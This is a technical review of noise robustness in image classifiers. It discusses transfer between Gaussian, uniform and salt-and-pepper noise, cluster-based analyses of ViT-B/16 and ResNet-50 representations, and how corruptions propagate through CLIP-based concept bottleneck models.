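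### What the low contrast does to the result

Both noises were added to greyscale pictures at 30% contrast to keep the two comparable, so this preparation cannot favour one specialist over the other. The low contrast does make the test much harsher than the same noise levels would be on full-contrast pictures. Every pixel lies between 0.35 and 0.65 before the noise is added, so the noise is more than three times as large relative to the picture. If we ignore clipping, uniform noise at a = 0.2 is equivalent to Gaussian noise of σ = 0.38 on a full-contrast photograph, which is the most severe step in ImageNet-C. Three of the eight uniform levels are stronger still. Salt-and-pepper specks stay fully black or white when the picture's contrast is reduced, so even the mildest level, p = 0.1, is equivalent to a σ of about 0.53.

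Partial transfer is hard to detect at such strengths. A ResNet-50 trained only on clean colour pictures was also near chance on both noises. A network trained on one noise might have become noticeably better at handling mild amounts of the other and still scored near chance at the strength tested. The experiment provides good evidence against full transfer under heavy noise, but much less evidence about mild noise.

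Low contrast may also have encouraged an unusually narrow solution. Before noise is added, every pixel lies between 0.35 and 0.65, so a network can learn to ignore pure black or white pixels and rely on the pixels around them. This rule works for salt-and-pepper noise but is useless for uniform noise, which alters every pixel. It is less reliable in full-contrast photographs, where some pixels really are black or white. Geirhos and colleagues did not test this explanation, but repeating the training at full contrast would test it.

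The comparison with people is less affected because people and networks saw equally grey, low-contrast pictures, and the a = 0 condition isolates the effect of the noise. In the 2017 experiments, GoogLeNet scored above 90% on full-contrast greyscale pictures and 81.7% at low contrast without noise, so reducing the contrast lowered its accuracy by roughly ten percentage points. Adding noise at a = 0.1 lowered it by another 48.

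A more serious gap is that Geirhos and colleagues collected no human data for salt-and-pepper noise in 2018. They relied on informal comparisons suggesting that people would find it about as hard as uniform noise. This doesn't affect the failure of transfer between networks, but it leaves the claim that people handle both noises without proper support. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann later filled much of the gap in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) by testing 48 children and three adults at noise levels of p = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.35. The adults' accuracy fell only moderately and was still far above chance at p = 0.35. Even children aged four to six lost about the same proportion of their noise-free accuracy as adults. VGG-19 and a newer network trained on the same 1.3 million ImageNet images did far worse than people.

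However, the conditions were easier than in 2018. The pictures kept their full contrast and stayed on screen for 300 milliseconds, participants had no time limit for answering, and the set included only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. The sample of three adults was also very small. The informal judgement of 2018 now looks reasonable, but human accuracy on the exact salt-and-pepper pictures from the training experiment is still unknown.

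### Gaussian training that did transfer

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continued its training with Gaussian noise on half of the images in each batch. They tuned the noise's standard deviation, σ, and found the best results at about 0.5. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%. On ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severity levels, accuracy changed as follows.

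| Corruption in the test | Ordinary ResNet-50 | After Gaussian training, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 24% | 57% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% |
| Reduced contrast | 39% | 39% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% |

Training did not include salt-and-pepper noise, but accuracy rose as much on it as on Gaussian noise. Across all non-noise corruptions, average accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Training with fine-grained noise did not help with fog or the contrast corruption, both of which reduce contrast over large areas of the image.

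Rusak and colleagues attribute the earlier failure partly to the "vastly higher noise severities" in the 2018 experiments, and the conversion to full-contrast strengths supports this explanation. The 2018 models also started near chance and mostly stayed there, whereas Rusak and colleagues' network scored 24% on salt-and-pepper noise in a 1,000-class test even without noise training, which left room for an improvement to show.

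Clipping may have helped too. At σ = 0.5, about a third of the draws turn a mid-grey value fully black or fully white, so training with Gaussian noise exposed the network to many extreme values. Clipping cannot be the whole explanation, because the two strongest levels of uniform noise in 2018 clipped 17% and 44% of pixels, and the network trained specifically on uniform noise still failed.

The training method also matters. The 2018 specialists were trained from random weights on mostly noisy pictures, while Rusak and colleagues started with an already trained network and kept half the pictures clean. When they trained from scratch with Gaussian noise, their results were worse. They also compared their method with that of Ford and colleagues, who trained InceptionV3 from scratch and added noise to every picture, with σ drawn between 0 and 0.4. Ford and colleagues' method raised accuracy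 on salt-and-pepper noise only from 34.7% to 37.7%. Rusak and colleagues' method, which used continued training, half-clean batches and a fixed σ of 0.4, raised it from 38.5% to 59.4%.

The network of Ford and colleagues gained just as little on Gaussian noise itself, from 36.6% to 40.3%, so the weaker result should not be counted as a failure of transfer. The JPEG compression in ImageNet-C may be one reason for the small gain, since Ford and colleagues reported lower accuracy on the compressed files than on noise added directly in memory.

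### How much noisy training data a network needs

Half-clean batches work, but a smaller share of noisy pictures can also be enough. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) varied the share from 0 to 100% for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, repeating each setting ten times. Under salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.2, the network scored about 25% when trained without noisy pictures and about 91% when 10 to 20% of the training pictures were noisy, close to its accuracy on clean pictures. Similarly, accuracy under strong blur rose from about 20% to above 80%. Under Gaussian noise, accuracy improved greatly with as few as 5% noisy pictures, though it stayed lower at σ = 0.5 than at the milder settings.

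This result clearly shows that training on a known noise can protect a classifier against it with almost no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. It does not show whether the protection transfers to other noises, because Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested each model only on clean pictures and on the distortion from its own training. Their broader conclusion that a little noise prepares networks for real-world conditions therefore goes beyond the experiment. The better score under salt-and-pepper noise also does not show that this noise is easier to learn, because the Gaussian noise was stronger. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 has about four times the mean squared change of salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.2 before clipping, and about twice as much after it.

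Networks can also become tolerant of noise without being trained on any. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, found that three networks trained with SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled pictures by matching altered copies of them, did unusually well under uniform noise. The alterations were cropping, flipping, colour changes and blur. Networks trained on labelled pictures with the same alterations did equally well, so the benefit came from the alterations rather than the learning method. Adversarial training, in contrast, made networks more vulnerable to random distortions, and the effect grew with the strength of the training.

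### People and machines since 2018

The large advantage humans had in 2018 has mostly disappeared. For their 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues collected 85,120 new trials from 90 observers and tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most sets, and the largest improvements came from training on more pictures, from 14 million up to 940 million. Huber and colleagues also found that models trained on very large collections sometimes scored above people on salt-and-pepper noise. In *LAION-C* (2025), the best models matched or beat human observers on altered pictures designed to be unlike anything in web-scale training data. Those distortions were mosaics, occlusions and similar changes, and none of the reported ones was pixel noise.

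Two observers can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Error consistency measures how much they fail on the same pictures. It is (o − e)/(1 − e), where o is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means no more overlap than chance. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, applied it to 31 models and the human data from 2021. They grouped the distortions by how much each lowered human accuracy, so moderate noise and moderate blur are about equally hard for people.

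Under moderate uniform noise, convolutional networks such as ResNet made fairly human-like errors. Their errors were more human-like than those of vision transformers, a newer design that processes a picture as a set of patches. Under strong uniform noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell to nearly zero. People stayed above chance at a noise level of a = 0.6 but not at a = 0.9. Across distortions, no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another.

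Much of the drop to zero may be due to arithmetic rather than a change in how the networks process pictures. Suppose people score 50% and a network has fallen to 6.25%. Even if the network succeeds only on pictures that people also recognise, o is 0.5625 and e is 0.5, so error consistency cannot exceed 0.125. High accuracy also limits error consistency. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's error consistency with people must approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. Comparing errors is informative only where the two accuracies are similar and neither is extreme.

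### What a pass on one noise shows about another

Testing a network on Gaussian noise can nearly replace testing it on uniform noise, and vice versa. Rusak and colleagues measured how long a noise vector had to be before a network misclassified a picture, and took the median over the test set. They repeated this with a third noise, generated by a small second network that had learned which distribution did the most damage when applied independently to each pixel.

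| ResNet-50 model | Gaussian | Uniform | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian training, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 |
| Training against learned noise | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 |

The first two columns agree to within half a percent, even for the network that had trained on Gaussian noise and never on uniform noise. The central limit theorem predicts this for two noises with zero mean and independent values. The learned noise fools the first two networks at less than half the length. It is also independent from pixel to pixel, but its design allows a nonzero average change and dependence between the three colour channels, either of which would violate the assumptions behind that prediction. A good score under Gaussian noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to noise that shifts the average or changes the colour channels together.

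Salt-and-pepper noise falls between these cases. Gaussian training at moderate strength improved accuracy on it as much as on Gaussian noise, so passing a test on one gives some reason to expect a pass on the other. That inference is unsafe when the network has trained heavily on the noise in the test, as the 2018 specialists had. They scored more than 70% on the noise they had trained on and near 6% on the other. Anyone relying on a noise test therefore needs to know which noises were in the training data, and should keep at least one kind out of training for testing. The held-out noise should cover several strengths, starting with mild ones, because at a single harsh setting a network with partial tolerance can score no better than one with none.

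## How noise breaks up class clusters: ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10

In a good classifier, images of the same class usually produce similar activations, so their representations form a cluster. Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (*Coloring the Black Box*, 2019) saw this in small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the classification errors fell in fringe areas with less clearly defined activations. *HOLE* (Sudhanva Manjunath Athreya and Paul Rosen, December 2025, revised November 2026) measured how different types of noise affect such clusters. Salt-and-pepper noise damaged them most, but it was also about three times as strong as the Gaussian noise.

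### Building the clusters

Athreya and Rosen ran 200 CIFAR-10 test images, 20 from each class, through ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 layers numbered 0 to 11. At each layer they recorded the activations and calculated the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of images. They then raised a threshold from zero, linking two images once it reached the distance between them. Images connected by a chain of links count as one cluster, so the number of clusters falls from 200 to one as the threshold rises. The order in which clusters merge shows whether images of the same class join before different classes do.

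This is a simple case of persistent homology, a method from topology that tracks which features of a shape survive as the scale changes. *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (Purvine, Brown and colleagues, 2022) had already applied topological methods to the hidden layers of image classifiers. When only the clusters matter, the procedure here is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, a much older method that repeatedly merges the two clusters whose nearest members are closest. A well-known weakness of single linkage is that a few images lying between two classes can merge them into one cluster, even if all the other images are well separated. Noise that displaces a handful of images can therefore change the result a lot.

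Two scores compare the clusters with the true classes. With N images in total,

purity = (1/N) × the sum, over clusters, of the number of images from the cluster's commonest class,

homogeneity = (1/N) × the sum, over classes, of the largest number of its images found in one cluster.

Purity falls when clusters mix classes, and homogeneity falls when a class is split across clusters. (Elsewhere, "homogeneity" usually means something closer to purity.) If each of the 200 images is its own cluster, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 0.05. If all the images are in one cluster, purity is 0.1 and homogeneity is 1. Athreya and Rosen report both scores at the threshold that maximizes a weighted sum of the two.

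On clean images, homogeneity was 0.05 to 0.07 in layers 0 to 6, which means almost no clustering by class. It reached 0.23 at layer 9, 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11. Purity was at least 0.95 in every layer, including those with almost no class clustering, so high purity alone is weak evidence that images cluster by class.

### What the noise did

The tests included Gaussian, uniform, salt-and-pepper, speckle and Poisson noise. Speckle noise adds an error proportional to each pixel's brightness, and Poisson noise imitates the random arrival of photons at a sensor.

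| Noise | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 89.5% |
| Speckle | 94.5% | 59.0% |
| Uniform | 93.0% | 76.0% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 91.5% | 63.0% |
| Poisson | 89.5% | 10.0% |
| Salt-and-pepper, p = 0.10 | 62.0% | 10.0% |

With ten equally common classes, chance accuracy is 10.0%. ResNet-50 scored exactly 10.0% under two different types of noise, which suggests that it predicted the same class for every image, much as ResNet-152 predicted "bottle" under strong uniform noise. Random guessing on 200 images would typically give an accuracy a percentage point or two above or below 10.0%.

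Under Gaussian noise, the classes in ViT-B/16's layer 11 still formed recognisable clusters, but different classes merged at lower thresholds than on clean images. Under salt-and-pepper noise, most classes had merged into a single cluster by the second stage of the diagram. The pattern was similar but more severe in the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50, where Gaussian noise left some class structure and salt-and-pepper noise removed nearly all of it.

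Each noise score was measured on 200 images, so one image changes it by half a percentage point. For ViT-B/16, the scores under uniform and Gaussian noise differ by three images, and clean accuracy ranged from 95.0% to 98.0% across ten different samples of 200. The order of the four milder noises is therefore uncertain for this network. The fall to 62.0% is far too large to be sampling error, since its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 69%.

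Athreya and Rosen conclude that the vision transformer is much more robust than ResNet-50. That is true of these two networks, but the difference in architecture may not be the reason. ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters and was more accurate to begin with. It was also fine-tuned on 5,000 images, while ResNet-50 was fine-tuned on 15,000.

### Impulses or strength?

*HOLE* reports "moderate erosion" of the clusters under Gaussian noise and severe disruption under salt-and-pepper noise. It treats this as a difference between kinds of noise, but the salt-and-pepper noise was also stronger, with about three times the mean squared change of the Gaussian noise. A fair comparison would raise the Gaussian σ to about 0.18 or lower the salt-and-pepper p to about 0.03, and Athreya and Rosen report neither.

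The paper also gives no width for the uniform noise. If it was a = 0.1, in line with the other two settings, the uniform noise was only a third as strong as the Gaussian noise. ResNet-50 classified 26 more images correctly under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise, which hints that the uniform noise was weaker, since Rusak and colleagues found the two almost exactly equal in effect at matched strength. If so, uniform, Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise rank in the same order by damage as by strength, and the experiment gives no separate evidence about impulses.

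The results for Poisson and speckle noise also don't support the idea that impulses are especially harmful. Poisson noise has no isolated black and white specks, yet ResNet-50's accuracy fell to chance under it. An earlier version of the study described both speckle and salt-and-pepper noise as greater threats than additive noise. In the revised version, speckle is the mildest noise for ViT-B/16, though it lowers ResNet-50's accuracy slightly more than Gaussian noise does.

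A larger problem is that the main experiment's accuracies don't match those from another experiment in the same study. Athreya and Rosen also tested ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's corrupted version of CIFAR-10. With Gaussian noise at severity 5 (σ = 0.10), accuracy averaged 68.3% over three samples of 200 images. The same network scored 91.5% at the same σ in the main experiment. Even at severity 1 (σ = 0.04), its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was only 88.7%.

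Image enlargement might explain the gap of 23 percentage points, which is too large to come from differences between samples. ViT-B/16 normally takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each CIFAR-10 pixel covers a block of 7 by 7. CIFAR-10-C adds noise to the small image, and enlargement then spreads each pixel's error over a whole block. Noise added after enlargement is much finer, and the average error over each block is only a seventh as large. If the main experiment added its noise after enlargement, its Gaussian test was much milder than the value of σ suggests.

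The 30-point gap between Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise depends heavily on how the noise was applied. Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C form did nearly as much damage as the salt-and-pepper noise, at about a third of its nominal strength. It is also unstated whether the salt-and-pepper noise was drawn separately for red, green and blue. At p = 0.10, separate draws alter at least one channel in about 27% of pixels, mostly producing coloured specks, while a shared draw turns 10% of pixels pure black or white. The mean squared change is the same in both cases. Some models built on CLIP, which the next section describes, show the opposite ranking of noises, so there is little reason to treat this ranking as general.

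### Merging and shattering

The CIFAR-10-C test also seems to contradict the main experiment about what happens to the clusters. There, classes merged. On CIFAR-10-C they broke into pieces:

| Images | Accuracy | Clusters at layer 11 | Purity | Average share of a class in its largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.8% | 33 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian, severity 1 | 88.7% | 58 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
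| Gaussian, severity 3 | 75.2% | 83 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Gaussian, severity 5 | 68.3% | 128 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

The last column equals homogeneity when the classes are the same size. At severity 5, the largest cluster of a typical class held about seven of the class's 20 images, down from 17 on clean images. Because purity stayed high, Athreya and Rosen conclude that corruption breaks up classes without mixing them.

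High purity is weak evidence for this, because a cluster containing a single image is always pure, and if 200 images form 128 clusters, at least 56 contain a single image. The two descriptions may well refer to the same damage at different thresholds. Suppose noise spreads the images of each class so far apart that some are closer to another class than to their own. A low threshold then leaves the classes in fragments, and a threshold high enough to join the fragments also joins different classes, so no threshold produces ten clean clusters.

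### Can clusters reveal damage that accuracy misses?

The strongest claim for cluster measures is that they can reveal problems before accuracy falls. Athreya and Rosen support this claim with an experiment on noise-free images, in which they rounded the weights in ViT-B/16's linear layers to 8-bit numbers, a common way to make a model smaller. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.0%. Layer 10 had a homogeneity of 0.71 before the rounding and 0.61 after it, while layer 11 had 0.85 before and 0.80 after. Purity hardly changed.

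Both changes are small for samples of this size. The accuracy difference is only four images, and even if the 8-bit network got four images newly wrong and none newly right, four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. The study's separate measurements of the uncompressed network gave homogeneity scores of 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11, so the score moved by 0.06 and 0.02 without any compression. The comparison is more reliable than this suggests if both versions of the network saw the same images, but it still rests on three samples.

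The drop in homogeneity is also roughly what we would expect from the loss of accuracy. Mild motion blur in CIFAR-10-C lowered the network's accuracy by the same 2.0 points and the corresponding cluster score by 0.03. Across all 12 corrupted settings in that test, which cover Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, the rank correlation between accuracy and the cluster score is 0.93. The cluster score therefore probably measures something real, but so far it adds little to what accuracy already shows.

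After compression, ResNet-50's accuracy stayed at 89.5% while its cluster diagram visibly deteriorated. But the compression rounded only the weights of linear layers, and a standard ResNet-50 has just one, at the very end, after the stage where Athreya and Rosen measured the clusters. Rounding that layer's weights cannot change the activations they measured. Something else must have altered the diagram, perhaps a different sample or display setting, so the result should not count as hidden damage from compression.

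Calculating the cluster score requires the true class of every image, and anyone with those labels can measure accuracy directly, although *HOLE* describes the score as an "accuracy-free indicator". Counting clusters at a fixed threshold needs no labels, but the count depends on the number of images. The uncompressed ViT-B/16 had 23 clusters at layer 11 with 250 images and 260 with 1,000. A ViT-Base network from a different fine-tuning run, with 98.6% accuracy, had only 37 clusters with 1,000 images.

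### Geometry as a forecast

A convincing warning sign must predict a failure that has not yet been measured. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether geometry can do this in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They trained networks with five architectures and many training settings on classes such as those of CIFAR-10, and measured the geometry of each class's cloud of representations. Then they tested how well the same representations could separate classes the networks had never seen, such as those of CIFAR-100. Networks with almost identical accuracy on the training classes differed markedly on the new ones, and geometry predicted the differences far better than accuracy did.

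Their measures come from a formula for how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds. Let N_crit be the smallest number of random dimensions onto which one can project the representations and still have at least an even chance that the classes are separable. Then

N_crit = P·D / (Ψ(1 + R⁻²)),

where P is the number of classes, D is the effective dimension of the clouds, R is their effective radius and Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1. A low N_crit means the classes are easy to separate. Small D, small R and large Ψ all help.

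Low dimension (D) and low utility both predicted worse performance on new classes, even though low D makes the familiar classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues interpret this as overspecialisation, meaning that the network has discarded variation that its own task did not need but another task would. They found the same pattern in 20 publicly available ImageNet architectures, each released with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy, but the older ones did better on unfamiliar data where they had higher D and utility.

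This finding makes it harder to treat compact clusters as a good sign, as *HOLE* generally does. A tight cluster on clean images may mean that a network recognises the class reliably, or that it has discarded information it will need later. However, the finding concerns unseen classes and may not apply to noisy pixels. Researchers could test this by measuring clean-image geometry in many networks of similar accuracy, then checking which ones fail when noise is added at several matched strengths.

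## Following noise from embedding to prediction: three concept models built on CLIP

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image against a list of concepts that people can inspect, then picks a class using only those scores. Researchers can therefore follow noise through the network one stage at a time. Zhang and colleagues did so with three concept models built on CLIP, an image and text model from OpenAI. They also measured the strength of every corruption, which lets us compare noises of nearly equal strength. In that comparison, Gaussian noise does more damage than salt-and-pepper noise, the reverse of the ranking in the previous section.

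### From image to concepts to class

OpenAI trained CLIP to match images from the web with their captions. The image encoder in these experiments is a ViT-B/16, the same architecture as in the previous section, and it turns an image into an embedding z of 512 numbers. With about 86 million parameters, it is far too large for a person to trace. The concept layer compares z with one vector c_k per concept, usually as

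s_k = z·c_k / ‖c_k‖².

DCBM forms its concepts by cutting clean training images into segments and clustering the segments' embeddings, which gives 2,048 concepts for ImageNet. Label-free CBM and Post-hoc CBM use 4,589 concepts that start as words, which CLIP's text encoder converts into vectors. Only DCBM applies a softmax, a_k = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j), which makes all the activations positive and sum to 1.

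All three models standardize each concept's activation before the last stage:

ã_k = (a_k − μ_k) / σ_k,

where μ_k and σ_k are that concept's mean and standard deviation on clean images. A linear classifier then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the ã_k. Zhang and colleagues fitted every stage on clean images and kept it fixed during the tests.

They ran each test image through the models twice, once clean and once corrupted, and compared the results at every stage. The images came from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. Four of the ten corruptions were the published ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C versions of Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression. The other six imitated sensor and transmission faults: pixel dropout, salt-and-pepper noise, scattered blobs, one large masked patch, missing rows and columns, and a regular grid of dead pixels. For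 pixel dropout and salt-and-pepper noise, p rose from 0.01 at severity 1 to 0.22 at severity 5.

Zhang and colleagues set these levels before testing any model, using PSNR and the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares two images x and y within small windows:

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)].

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² is the variance, σ_xy is the covariance between the two images, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Averaged over all windows, SSIM is 1 for identical images and falls as edges and textures stop lining up. The target was about 25 dB at severity 1, and 12 to 14 dB with an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40 at severity 5. The corruptions matched these targets only roughly, and at severity 5 the SSIM is 0.14 for salt-and-pepper noise and 0.67 for the large masked patch.

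### Similar embeddings, different concepts

At severity 5 on ImageNet, averaged over the ten corruptions, the results were as follows.

| | DCBM | Label-free | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 70% | 75% | 72% |
| Cosine similarity of clean and corrupted embeddings | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Images whose top concept changes | 91% | 83% | 82% |
| Rank correlation across all concepts | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
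| Accuracy on corrupted images | 27% | 35% | 32% |

The first similarity is the same for all three models because they share an encoder. With noise, only about one of an image's five highest concepts remained in the top five. An explanation that lists the top concepts would therefore be mostly different from the clean image's, but the model would present it in the same way.

Even mild noise often changes a model's top concept, but the change is a poor sign that the prediction is wrong. With salt-and-pepper noise at severity 1 on CIFAR-10, DCBM's top concept changed in 78% of images while accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Many concepts in a bank of thousands are nearly interchangeable, so a small shift can replace the top concept with another that supports the same class.

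### Dividing by a tiny spread

For one photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo, a small shift in activation became large after standardization. Pixel dropout at severity 3 lowered the activation of DCBM's top concept from 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁴. The 2,048 activations must sum to 1, so they average about 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, and this concept's standard deviation on clean images is 3 × 10⁻⁵. Its standardized activation therefore fell from +4.4 to +1.6. The concept contributed much less to the correct class, and the prediction changed to American egret. Under motion blur at the same severity, the photograph's concepts changed order just as visibly, but the weighted sum still favoured the cockatoo.

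Common monitoring measures, such as the sum, length and entropy of the activations, do not detect the change. The softmax fixes the sum at 1. Length and entropy depend on which values occur, but not on which concept has which value, so neither would change if two concepts exchanged activations. The set of values also barely changes, because all the activations lie close to 1/2048. Even at severity 5, the length of DCBM's activation vector changed by less than 0.1% and its entropy by less than 0.001. Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring ranks instead, but their rank measures compare each image with a clean copy, which a deployed system would not have.

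Standardization makes the damage visible but does not cause it. Subtracting μ_k and dividing by σ_k is a fixed change of units, which a linear classifier could absorb into its weights without altering any prediction. The cockatoo concept lost 12% of its activation, while clean images typically vary by only about 6%, so the shift was already large relative to the differences the classifier uses to separate images. The two models without a softmax also had a new top concept in more than 80% of images.

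### How much of the embedding survives

Zhang and colleagues describe the embedding as "largely preserved" and locate the main change in the concept layer. However, a cosine similarity of 0.72 indicates less similarity than it seems to. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used 5,000 photographs and found that the embeddings of two different photographs in CLIP's vision transformer have an average cosine similarity of 0.47. CLIP embeddings share a large common component, and noise can leave that component intact while destroying much of what distinguishes one image from another.

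For a rough estimate, suppose every embedding has length 1 and consists of a shared part, which accounts for 0.47 of its squared length, and an image-specific part, which accounts for the other 0.53. If noise changes only the image-specific part, and r is the correlation between that part's clean and noisy versions, the cosine similarity is 0.47 + 0.53r. A cosine similarity of 0.72 gives r = 0.47, close to the measured rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.48. For Gaussian noise at severity 5, the cosine similarity of 0.59 gives r = 0.23, and the measured rank correlations are 0.15 to 0.22. The baseline of 0.47 comes from different photographs, so the close agreement may be partly luck. Still, most of the reordering seems to be what we should expect once standardization subtracts the part that all images share.

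Zhang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier directly on the 512 embedding values, without concepts. Averaged over the ten corruptions at severity 3 on ImageNet, its accuracy fell by 23.0 points, from 79.7% to 56.7%. The concept models lost 22.3 to 24.7 points. So on ImageNet the concept layer adds little to the drop in accuracy, and noise does most of its damage inside the encoder.

On the bird photographs, the concept layer does increase the accuracy loss. The direct classifier lost 22.3 points, Post-hoc 26.9, Label-free 35.4 and DCBM 40.7. Bird species often differ only in small details, and these concept banks are smaller than the ImageNet ones, so the final classifier may have fewer other concepts to rely on when some shift. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they note that they cannot tell from their measurements how much accuracy is lost at each stage.

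### Different noises at nearly equal strength

At severity 5 on ImageNet, DCBM scored 5% under Gaussian noise, 18% under salt-and-pepper noise and 23% under pixel dropout. Gaussian noise did the most damage even though it was the weakest of the three, with a PSNR of 13.4 dB compared with 11.4 dB for salt-and-pepper and 12.8 dB for dropout. Choosing severities with similar PSNR gives a fairer comparison. Each cell below gives the measured PSNR and DCBM's accuracy.

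| Images | Gaussian | Pixel dropout | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, mild | 21.4 dB: 45% | 21.5 dB: 45% | 20.1 dB: 46% |
| ImageNet, strong | 15.8 dB: 15% | 15.1 dB: 29% | 16.4 dB: 36% |
| ImageNet, very strong | 13.4 dB: 5% | 12.8 dB: 23% | 13.7 dB: 28% |
| CIFAR-10, very mild | 24.6 dB: 67% | 26.1 dB: 93% | 25.3 dB: 93% |
| CIFAR-10, mild | 20.3 dB: 40% | 21.1 dB: 88% | 20.5 dB: 87% |

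In the first row, the noises have similar effects, as the flat-boundary argument predicts for matched strengths. The other rows contradict this prediction. On CIFAR-10, DCBM's accuracy falls to 44% only when salt-and-pepper noise reaches 11.7 dB, about seven times the strength of the Gaussian noise at 20.3 dB.

The other two models show the same gaps. For the pairs at about 16 dB on ImageNet, Label-free scored 23% under Gaussian noise and 44% under salt-and-pepper noise, and Post-hoc scored 21% and 41%. For the pairs at about 20.4 dB on CIFAR-10, Label-free scored 40% and 89%, and Post-hoc scored 44% and 89%. All three models use the same embeddings, so these results are closer to one finding than to three independent ones.

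One exception occurred on the bird photographs at severity 1, where the Label-free model scored 62% under Gaussian noise, 57% under salt-and-pepper noise and 53% under pixel dropout. On ImageNet at that severity, pixel dropout is weaker than Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise is about as strong, so unequal strength probably does not explain this. By severity 5, Gaussian noise was again the most harmful.

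For corruptions other than pixel noise, mean squared change predicts accuracy poorly. JPEG compression at severity 5 measures 24.7 dB and left DCBM with 24% accuracy on ImageNet. The large masked patch measures 11.8 dB, about twenty times the mean squared change, but left DCBM with 47%. SSIM does not reliably predict accuracy either. In the mild ImageNet pair, accuracy was the same for dropout and Gaussian noise, although the images had an SSIM of 0.66 with dropout and 0.46 with Gaussian noise.

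### Why dense noise might do more harm

Gaussian noise changes every pixel, while pixel dropout and salt-and-pepper noise leave most pixels unchanged. With those two, a network could recognise an object from the untouched areas. Whether any areas remain untouched depends on the size of the encoder's patches, which may explain why the gap is so much larger on CIFAR-10.

ViT-B/16 first cuts a 224 by 224 image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes weighted sums over each patch. In an ImageNet photograph with salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.03, the average patch contains nearly eight specks, and almost every patch has at least one. Each weighted sum then includes many small errors, so by the central limit theorem the effect is similar to that of Gaussian noise. In an enlarged CIFAR-10 image, however, each patch overlaps only about ten original pixels. If the same noise is added before enlargement,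 about three quarters of the patches contain no specks, whereas Gaussian noise affects every patch.

The embeddings fit this account. For the CIFAR-10 pair at about 20.4 dB, cosine similarity with the clean embedding was 0.82 under Gaussian noise and 0.91 under salt-and-pepper noise. When stronger salt-and-pepper noise lowered the similarity to 0.82, accuracy was 44%, close to the 40% under Gaussian noise. So the difference between the two noises' effects arose in the encoder, before the model used the concepts.

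At about 16 dB on ImageNet, specks reach practically every patch, so patch size cannot explain the 21-point gap. Several differences in how Zhang and colleagues prepared the images might explain it.

- **Colour.** Their specks are pure black or white, while the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C draws a separate error for each channel, which produces coloured grain. Filters that add the channels respond more strongly to the black and white specks, and filters that compare channels respond more strongly to the coloured grain. Repeating the test with grey Gaussian noise, or with specks drawn separately for each channel, would show how much this matters.
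- **Compression.** The Gaussian images come from the compressed ImageNet-C files. Ford and colleagues found that a network trained on Gaussian noise scored 57% at severity 5 when they added the noise in memory, and only 10% on the published files. An ordinary network lost less than four points, averaged over all severities, and CLIP is probably closer to that case. Compression also complicates the matching. The Gaussian noise measured at 15.8 dB began as σ = 0.26, which would be about 13 dB after clipping alone. At 13 dB, salt-and-pepper noise leaves roughly 25% accuracy, so matching by the original strength would halve the gap.
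- **Resizing.** ImageNet-C images are already 224 pixels wide. If the specks went onto larger photographs that the software then reduced, the reduction would have averaged some of them away. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, calculate that a properly smoothed reduction from 384 to 224 pixels leaves only about a third of the noise energy per pixel.

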